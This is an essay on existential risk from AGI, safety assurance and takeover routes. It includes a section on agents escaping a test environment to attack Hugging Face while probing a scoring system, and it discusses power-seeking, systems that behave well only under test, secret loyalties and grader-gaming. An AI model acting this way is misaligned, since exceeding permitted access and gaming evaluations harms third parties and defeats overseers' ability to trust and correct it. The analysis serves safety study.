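# Existential Risk from AGI and the Case for Heavy Assurance

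## What is being claimed, and in what terms?

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the possibility that AI systems as capable as people, or more so, could cause human extinction or take the future permanently out of human hands. Computer scientists and philosophers have debated it for decades. Engineers who work on the safety of aircraft and nuclear plant have brought a demand to that debate. In their trade, the maker of a flight-control system has to show that a deadly failure is extremely rare before the aircraft carries passengers. If AI could destroy far more than an aircraft, its developers should have to show at least as much. In steps, the argument is this:

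1. AGI, or a superintelligence that far surpasses people, could take over or destroy society.
2. The probability of this is not negligible.
3. The greater a harm, the rarer it must be before anyone may accept the risk of it.
4. Whoever says that the harm is rare enough must demonstrate it; nobody may simply assume it.

Therefore the developers of such systems owe society very strong assurance, much stronger than ordinary software gets.

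Proponents of the argument also complain that governments' current requirements for AI developers, and the developers' own testing, are far too weak for the danger that both governments and developers describe.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), a two-page position paper, most bluntly states both the existential risk from AGI and the need for heavy assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby, both specialists in critical software, write that existential threats, "even at low probability, are of such significance that massive assurance is required". They add that regulators, meanwhile, give much of their attention to trivial tests and to protections inside the large language models (LLMs) that power chatbots.

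Other writers defend single premises at more length. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might end up in charge, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes up the idea in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*. In Russell's reconstruction of the reasoning, human power over the world comes from intelligence, so more intelligent systems would have more power, and it is unclear how people would keep control of them. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the link between harm and rarity, arguing that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio addresses the duty to demonstrate safety in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, observing that people who see no cause for worry cannot supply a method for demonstrably controlling even today's advanced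 systems.

The premises depend on one another, because whether a probability is "not negligible" depends on what is at stake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of rain is negligible to a picnicker, but the same chance of a crash would ground an airline. So someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely can reject the argument only if that probability is negligible for a harm of that size, and if they can support their estimate.

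### The basic terms

AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A satnav plans routes better than most taxi drivers but can do nothing else, whereas an AGI could take over a company's accounts one week and its legal drafting the next, and do both as well as the regular staff. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human performance in nearly all fields, much as good programs already do in chess, where the world champion has no realistic hope of beating them.

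In a takeover, AI systems, or a few people using them, gain lasting control of a society against the will of its members. In a loss of control, AI systems act outside anyone's effective direction, and people cannot regain control or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. If a society willingly handed control to AI, that would not be a takeover in this sense, although it might be just as permanent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, a weekly commentary, describes an ongoing dispute over whether people should ever hand the future to AI on purpose, and he expects strong pressure to do so.

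Permanence also separates existential from catastrophic risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines existential catastrophes as those from which humanity could not recover. Extinction is the obvious case, but the paper also counts a permanent dystopia, so a takeover in which nobody died could be existential if it lasted. The Black Death killed some 200 million people, by the paper's figure, but was not existential because the societies it struck recovered.

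A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm, such as a toy on the stairs. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft whose nose pitches down without a pilot's command. The paper places hazards in a system's surroundings rather than in its mechanism, since the same toy is harmless in the toy box. The US aviation regulator accordingly certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and never software by itself. This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may draft a wedding speech for one customer and operate a company's servers for the next, because its maker does not know most of the settings in which it will be used.

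*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby's main report on the subject, treats risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. If a cracked phone screen costs £200 and happens every two years, while a house fire costs £300,000 and happens once in 3,000 years, each has an expected loss (size of harm times probability) of £100 a year. Most people insure the house and not the phone, because only the fire could ruin them. Engineers can usually lower a risk by making the harm rarer, or by planning for recovery so that the harm is milder. Bloomfield and Rushby urge AI companies to plan for recovery, but an existential harm is by definition one without recovery, so it has to be prevented or stopped before it is complete.

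Assurance is the work of justifying, with evidence and argument, the claim that a system's harmful failures will stay below a stated rate. It resembles paying a mechanic to inspect a used car and write down why the brakes will hold, rather than taking the seller's word or going for a short drive. In the conference paper, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for two judgements: how safe the system is, and how far anyone should trust that answer. The second matters because an assessor who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty, and a claim that a disaster has odds of one in a million provides little reassurance if the reasoning behind it is that likely to be mistaken.

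An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is that a system is safe. Bloomfield (2026) adopts a definition in *Understanding* that requires the case to show convincingly that the system is "adequately dependable for a given application in a given environment". Similarly, a prosecutor in a criminal trial must explain how the exhibits bear on the charge, and the defence may attack the explanation as well as the exhibits.

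Some definitions of assurance emphasise stakeholders' confidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance as a state in which the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence that a system, within its scope and throughout its life, will achieve what its makers intend without unacceptable risk. The framework requires an assurance case to justify that confidence. But confidence is easier to produce than understanding, and this worries Bloomfield. Automated tools can now produce safety documents that read well even when nobody understands the system they describe. He generalises a principle from British nuclear regulation that the people who make a decision should understand the risks well enough to take responsibility for it. By that standard, an executive who approves a model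 because its safety documentation is long, without understanding the risks, has not received assurance.

A guardrail is a safeguard that developers train into a model, or attach to it, so that it refuses or filters harmful requests. A guard is a separate, simpler component outside the model that checks the model's actions and can block them. In a bank, training cashiers to turn down suspicious withdrawals is a guardrail, while a time lock on the vault is a guard, and it works the same way whether or not a cashier has taken a bribe. Guards can be simple because checking is often easier than doing. For example, a nuclear reactor's protection system monitors a few flows, temperatures and pressures and does not need a detailed picture of the core. None of the company or government frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined in 2024 mentioned this kind of architecture. The frameworks relied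 on adjustments to the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby liken to a fox guarding the henhouse.

### Where the demand comes from

Robin Bloomfield works at City St George's, University of London. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, also names him among past and present colleagues at Adelard, a British firm whose work includes nuclear safety. John Rushby works at SRI International, a research institute in California. They describe themselves as outsiders to AI, users rather than researchers or developers, but they are established in safety engineering. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and both were writing about assuring AI software in 1988, Bloomfield for a nuclear-industry volume and Rushby in a report that NASA also issued.

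Bloomfield and Rushby have learned from their field where safety work tends to fail. By their account, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when people decided what the requirements should be. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, so even a perfect check against the requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

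Bloomfield and Rushby complain in their main report that discussions of AI policy don't adequately define "existential" risk, and this history gives their complaint weight. Nobody can show that a hazard is rare before someone has said what the hazard is. "AI takes over" describes an outcome but not the circumstances that lead to it, and an engineer needs to know those circumstances in order to remove them or make them rare.

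The two engineers' 2025 position paper calls the existential threats remote, arguing that AGI needs real intelligence and that current technology is a long way from delivering it. The engineers also dispute the inference Russell draws from Turing, replying that humanity owes its power to cooperation, society and culture rather than specifically to intelligence. If they are right, intelligence alone would not make a machine powerful. But a machine might still gain power by cooperating with people or with copies of itself, so their reply weakens the inference without ruling out the threat.

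Bloomfield and Rushby worry more about what they call AFGI, for "artificial fairly good (or fairly general) intelligence", by which they mean systems only a little stronger than those of 2025, acting together with people. Employers might replace staff with software that is just good enough, or keep the staff and let the software make their work worse. Mediocre information could spread until people stop trusting institutions. Bloomfield and Rushby think such harms could reverse decades of progress even if no user is malicious. They call the focus on long-term existential risk a distraction "amounting to regulatory capture", meaning that regulation comes to serve the industry it should restrain.

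The writers who most bluntly demand heavy assurance have little faith in the factual premises behind it. But they argue that if a government says AI may end society, it must ask for proof strong enough for a risk that large. Such a government mostly gets red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave, and the writers' main report judges this hopelessly weak for the risk in question. One can share their complaint while expecting no takeover, but it is harder to use their doubts as a reason to relax. Price holds that experts who dismiss a catastrophe must first ask how likely they are to be wrong, then compare the answer with the certainty that so large a harm demands. That test also applies to the judgement that AGI is far away.

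### Dependability or trustworthiness

The dispute about tests stems from a disagreement about what to trust. On the trustworthiness view, which Bloomfield and Rushby attribute to much of the AI field, developers should make the AI component itself reliable and "align" it so that it pursues what people want. Bloomfield and Rushby hold the dependability view, on which engineers should trust the component as little as possible and build the rest of the system so that the component's mistakes do no harm. In a self-driving car, for example, a developer with the first view trains the vision software until it hardly ever misses a pedestrian. A developer with the second view also wants good vision software, but assumes that it will sometimes miss a pedestrian and adds an independent sensor that can apply the brakes. Several such layers make up defence in depth, in which no single failure leads to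 disaster.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue against relying on the component because of how language models work. They call everything an LLM produces a "hallucination" because the model generates its answers instead of looking them up. Further training suppresses useless and harmful answers, but it cannot suppress them all, because the defects are individually rare and very numerous. They conclude that aligning opaque models is an intractable problem, and that engineers should aim for the safe use of AI instead of safe AI.

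Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their own approach becomes harder to apply as the AI takes over more of the system. A guard for a car's vision may itself need AI. For a general assistant, it is hard even to specify what a correct action would be, so the guard has little to check against. Some harms also occur when the model is working well, such as when it helps a terrorist design a weapon. Against superintelligence, the only outside protection the position paper offers is "coordinated destructive resistance" by society. That is a weak defence, which explains why other people with the same fears still focus on the model. Bengio agrees that no one can yet demonstrate control, but he wants a massive collective effort to find out how to align and control a superintelligence, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would stop trying to align models.

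### Capability in late 2026

Bloomfield and Rushby called AGI remote in October 2025, but developments over the following year have made that judgement easier to dispute. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, but only after a preview limited to trusted partners. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government had asked for the limit so that it could assess the model's capabilities. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). In November Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

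The "AGI era" is a company's description of its own product, and it doesn't establish whether AGI has arrived. A more concrete sign is GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI restricts to approved customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, contrasts with this. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, claimed that it surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, grants that it solves extremely hard problems, but finds that it struggles to work out what the user wanted and tends to pursue whatever an automated grader would reward. This is one reviewer's judgment, though he reports that most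 of the feedback he saw was also negative. If he is right, Astra does not match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, so it is not AGI as defined here. It does look much like the fairly good, fairly general intelligence that Bloomfield and Rushby considered the more urgent danger.

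## How could AI take over a society?

Researchers have described three main routes to a takeover: AI systems might seek power for their own ends, a few people might use AI to seize power, or institutions might stop needing people and slowly stop serving them. Each route has several steps, and reliably preventing any one of them blocks that route.

### AI systems that seek power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the route on which AI systems act for themselves. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and chose 2070 as his horizon because many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. The argument has six premises:

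1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look good enough to deploy.
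4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with severe effects (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones hold, and Carlsmith attaches a probability to each.

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is competent but unintended, and results from a problem with the system's objectives. By this definition, an employee who steals from the company is misaligned, while one who gives a bad presentation is only incompetent. Most misalignment would not threaten society. If a flaw in its objectives led an AI running an electricity grid to cut off one of two towns during storms, people might die, but the AI would not resist the engineers who came to repair it. Carlsmith worries about systems that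 try to gain or keep power.

AI systems might try to take over because power helps with almost any objective, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing so. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, and to prevent anyone from changing its objectives. It could have these reasons without hating people. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, rewarding them only for hiding or finding. The players learned to control blocks and ramps because those objects affected who won.

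This gives a system with bad objectives a motive to seek power, but it could be weak. A system whose only objective is to meet today's delivery schedule has little to gain from a plan that takes years. Designers can also try to build limits on power-seeking into the objectives, restrict what the system can do, or control the situations it faces.

Companies are unlikely to release a system that is obviously failing, so the dangerous systems are the ones that do well in tests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's premises into its own claims, lists as a precondition that some systems can tell whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well until its developers release it. Even a system with no plan to do this may encounter situations after release that nobody thought to test.

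Carlsmith uses a story about chimpanzees to explain the pressure to release AI systems. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and plan winning election campaigns. Once a pandemic starts, it becomes very hard not to use them, and candidates who refuse their help lose to candidates who accept it. Even if nobody is reckless at the outset, it is enough that many people could use the chimpanzees and that some are less careful than others.

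People may still notice the power-seeking and stop it, which Carlsmith calls correction. If a laboratory sees that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can shut the system down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove, so self-replication matters a great deal on this route. A power-seeking system would also face other obstacles. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, developing new technology often requires laboratories and physical experiments, and a system that outperforms any individual may still lose to a large organisation with good tools, including AI under human control.

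Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first and get caught, which would warn people of the problem. He doubts that these warnings will be enough. Training might remove only the lies that developers can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which misdeeds people will notice, so the warnings could stop while the problem remained. And some developers might continue despite the warnings. Similarly, emissions remain a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s.

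The argument depends most on the step from harmful power-seeking to permanent disempowerment, because anything before it amounts to a severe accident from which society could recover. Carlsmith's argument requires correction to fail everywhere that matters, but it does not assume that one system rules the world or that AI improves itself explosively. A dependable way to build systems that do not seek power would prevent this outcome, provided that it added little to the burden of development. If it added a lot, careful developers would fall behind careless ones, and governments would have to require everyone to use it.

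### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without permission. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. After a brief independent investigation, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

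The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers and moved to contain them. It later paused some of its training.

Carlsmith had described both parts of this five years earlier. He used the term "unintentional deployment" for a system that gains influence in the outside world by escaping a test environment. His examples of warning shots include agents that break out of containment, obtain resources without authorisation or tamper with their reward signals. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the agents obtained outside information that would help them with the task.

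The incident was still far from a takeover. The agents gained no lasting control over any institution, and they seem to have been trying to understand a test better. People discovered the attack and contained the agents within days. In Carlsmith's terms, correction worked, though the victim disclosed the attack four days before the developer traced it to its own systems. If similar incidents become rarer, developers may have fixed the problem or agents may have become better at avoiding notice, and no one could tell which from the number of incidents alone.

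### Baum's assessment of language models

Two years before the incident, an attack of this kind was on a list of things that language models could not do. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, took seven characteristics that earlier writers had linked to takeover and checked the models of the day against each. Six of them are abilities: increasing its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and doing economically valuable work. The seventh is having goals that would lead to a catastrophic takeover. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, combined them in a simple formula:

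R = P<sub>T</sub> × P<sub>K</sub>

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. P<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the AI is able to take over, which depends on the six abilities, and P<sub>K</sub> is the probability of catastrophe if it is able. Because R is the product of P<sub>T</sub> and P<sub>K</sub>, a model with terrible goals poses almost no takeover risk if it is unable to take over.

Baum found that the models lacked the capabilities for a takeover and were weakest at strategy. For example, researchers had asked GPT-4, then a leading model, for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. One of its failed attempts was "We need both to survive". The models were better at manipulation. One claimed to have poor eyesight and so persuaded a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In hacking and scientific research, however,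 people used the models as tools, whereas a takeover would need AI that acted on its own initiative. Baum rated the probability that the models could take over as low, "perhaps very low".

Of these findings, the one on hacking is now the most out of date. Baum described a gap between a tool that helps a human hacker and a system that runs an operation for its own purposes, but the Hugging Face agents chose a target that nobody had given them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber also found flaws in Firefox, which shows how strong the underlying skill has become. A joint operation by hundreds of agents takes more planning than a word puzzle, but the attack lasted only three days, so it is weak evidence that AI could pursue a plan for years against determined opposition. The attack is not evidence about whether AI could invent new weapons or run an economy without people.

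Baum warned that his seven characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover, so counting them can't show how close one is. He still recommended monitoring them. If they changed significantly, he wrote, stronger measures might be warranted, and these would have to come early because a takeover could leave nobody able to act. This reasoning was an argument against drastic rules in 2024, but after July 2026 it favours stricter ones, at least for systems that can hack.

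### Could people always outwit AI together?

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that even true AGI would be much of a threat by itself. They attribute human power to a kind of cooperation that depends on shared intentionality, the capacity to form alliances and persuade one another of new ideas until they become a team with common goals and a coordinated plan. They consider this capacity unique to humans. Wolves hunt in packs, but no wolf can persuade its pack to adopt a new idea. Programmers can make computers act together, but Bloomfield and Rushby don't consider that the same as forming a team. In their view, people can always act together to outwit AGI until it can form teams too.

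The Hugging Face agents are a problem for this argument. They each exchanged nearly sixty messages or files through a channel that nobody had approved, and more than half of them joined the attack. The idea probably started with a few agents and spread to the rest, and wolves cannot spread an idea in this way.

But the agents were all taking part in OpenAI's evaluation, so they may well have shared a goal from the start and had little need to persuade one another. Human alliances join people who want different things, and the good ones last for years under pressure. Three days of cooperation among agents from one company does not show that AI systems could form alliances like that.

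Copies of one AI system might not need diplomacy to work together because, unlike people, who begin with separate interests, they could begin with the same objective. Carlsmith suggests that such copies might coordinate and share information much better than human groups do. If so, AI could get the benefits of teamwork without the social abilities that Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind, and its lack of those abilities would offer less protection than the two suppose.

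The events of July gave more support to their claim about people. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contained the agents and METR examined what had happened, which is a fair example of people acting together. But the agents belonged to a company that wanted to stop them. The decision would have been harder if they had been making a large profit for their owner, or if several governments had relied on them. The objection gives a good reason to think that the agents of 2026 could not have taken over, but it does not justify the word "always".

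Bloomfield and Rushby add two caveats: AGI could be a great threat in the hands of bad actors, and people must be willing to act together. They mention Germany in 1933 as a society that thought it could exploit something dangerous and keep control of it. The two remaining routes to takeover begin when bad actors have AGI or people are unwilling to act together.

### A few people with obedient machines

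Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. Their organisation, Forethought, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters in its summary, *AI-enabled coups*, and warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. The AI would surpass the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack.

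Anyone planning a coup today needs many accomplices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd cannot be sure they will obey. He would not have this doubt if machines did the soldiers' work and obeyed only him.

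The plotters first need AI that can replace the people whose cooperation they lack, and then they need control of it. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways to get that control. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everybody. Or senior officials, in government or in an AI company, could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gather power until they could carry out a coup.

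Command of the AI systems is the most important step. Unlike on Carlsmith's route, where the AI disobeys its makers, the AI here can obey perfectly, which makes matters worse if the plotter is the one giving orders. Developers who taught a model to do whatever its owner wants would remove the danger of disobedience but increase the danger of an owner using the model to seize power. A model that also refused unlawful orders would offer some protection, much as a conscientious officer does.

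To block this route, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier had hidden a loyalty in its product, the others' products might still defend the government.

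Audits share a weakness that Carlsmith described for tests in general, since a system with a secret loyalty could behave impeccably until the one occasion that mattered. Spreading access makes a monopoly on power less likely, but Carlsmith expects more accidents as more organisations make their own decisions about risky systems, because some will be careless. Sharing one well-tested system avoids part of that added risk, whereas relying on several independent developers does not.

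Reducing one of the two dangers can already increase the other. OpenAI's limits on access to GPT-6 Cyber keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but they also give a small group abilities that everyone else lacks. That is a long way from a coup, and the restrictions may well be wise, but they make it important who belongs to the group and who is watching it.

A plotter would also be taking a risk himself. If he used AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might have stopped him, he would also remove the people who could stop the AI. If its objectives turned out to differ from his, the coup would have completed much of Carlsmith's route to AI takeover.

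### Institutions that no longer need people

In the third route, no person or AI plans a takeover, and every AI system may do what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

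In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to earn a living, and she can pay for it mainly because she earns one too. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their income and, with it, their influence over what the economy produces.

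Competition speeds up the process because companies that insist on human staff lose to those that don't. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers even less reason to hire people. As the state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies, it can listen less to its citizens, much like a government with large oil revenues. It has less reason to educate them, and automated surveillance lets it break up protests before they grow. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar change in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one without any healthy human believers.

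In the milder version of this scenario, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but lose their say over where society is going. In the harsher version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI businesses outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) charts the harsher version as a sequence from capable AI to widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people being unable to pay for basic needs. Companies and households may have adopted AI willingly, so this becomes a takeover in the strict sense only if people later want control back and cannot get it.

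Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the government tax the AI companies and share out the money would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Citizens would have little to bargain with if the state cut the payments.

The argument depends on how far institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since most no longer work, yet many governments treat them generously, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state needs, and that a vote counts for less once officials can safely ignore the result. Oil states partly support their case, but those states still need human soldiers and administrators. Nobody has observed a state that needs almost no one, so the last part of the argument goes beyond the evidence.

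The scenario also requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Public anger over lost jobs, for example, might interrupt it while workers can still strike and voters can still change the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion before that happens. Short pauses like OpenAI's would delay the process without changing the incentives behind it.

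Kulveit and colleagues suggest blocking this route by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI may own. They also want to measure the problem, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. But they expect restrictions on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because each one reduces profits and so gives companies a reason to evade it. Countries that restrict AI may also fall behind those that don't. They conclude that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

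Safety engineering of a single product would not be enough either. On this route, every action could get past a guard, because each could be something the owner wants and the law permits. Bloomfield and Rushby list gradual disempowerment among the slow developments to watch for. They want government agencies, regulators and citizens' groups to monitor AI's effects on society as well as the technology itself.

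## How likely is a takeover, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI takeover from past cases, as insurers do with house fires. Published probabilities instead come from surveys, in which people state a number, or from calculations that split a takeover into steps and estimate the probability of each. The published figures range from near zero to near certainty, partly because people disagree and partly because the questions cover different outcomes over different periods.

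### Surveys and forecasts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars) estimated the chances of various disasters. They spent several months trying to change one another's minds, but the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI hardly converged. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

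The superforecasters did worse than the experts at predicting progress in AI, which weakens the case for preferring their lower figures because of their record. Their median date for an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This error doesn't mean the superforecasters are wrong about the danger of AI, but a forecaster who expects slow progress has less reason to expect a disaster this century.

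A larger survey followed in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5%. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

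The group ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This round covered extinction as well as the likely date of human-level AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the median answer to the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

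The doubling probably overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. If two researchers in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. AI Impacts also heard from only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 researchers it invited, and nobody knows whether the rest would have answered similarly. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

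The figure's meaning also tends to change when people repeat it. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". But the researchers' estimate also included futures in which everyone survives and humans have no power. Many of them worry more about other risks. Portfolio notes that 83% were seriously concerned that AI would help spread false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers found that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can worry mostly about other risks and still accept that an existential catastrophe would be worse.

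The most careful recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In a slow scenario, where AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, the median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In a rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, they were 1%, 5% and 10%.

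These forecasts are about deaths, so they would include a plague that a terrorist designed with AI but not a bloodless takeover. The panel's forecast about democracy is closer to the question of takeover. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040. That is a warning about the political conditions for a coup, though a country can become authoritarian without AI.

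Combining the slow and rapid figures into one probability requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. The institute's best-known number for this, 23%, is easy to mistake for a probability. It is the share of panellists who the experts predicted would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The institute corrected its report after a critic pointed this out in November 2025, in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

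People inside AI companies have given some of the highest estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be misleading because they cover different periods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) shows an even wider range among prominent figures, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

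Estimates can depend largely on who is asked. Irving gave his in a series of interviews whose makers found their subjects through personal contacts and acknowledge that the sample is unrepresentative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Before a public discussion at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a question close to the one from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference from the researchers' 16.2% to the audience having chosen to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10% from 241 language models asked the 2023 question, but the models had probably absorbed published polls during training, so their agreement adds no evidence.

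In the newest poll, from October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. The poll did not ask for probabilities, and a researcher could call a 2% risk very plausible, so these answers cannot be compared with the percentages from other surveys.

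### Multiplying the steps

A calculation at least lets readers see where a number comes from. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises to estimate a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised the estimate to about 10%. In an essay contest entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain and surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. The respondents estimated the probability of each step, assuming that someone has built AGI and that the earlier steps have occurred. The middle column below gives their average answers, and the last column shows what happens if each answer is about a third lower.

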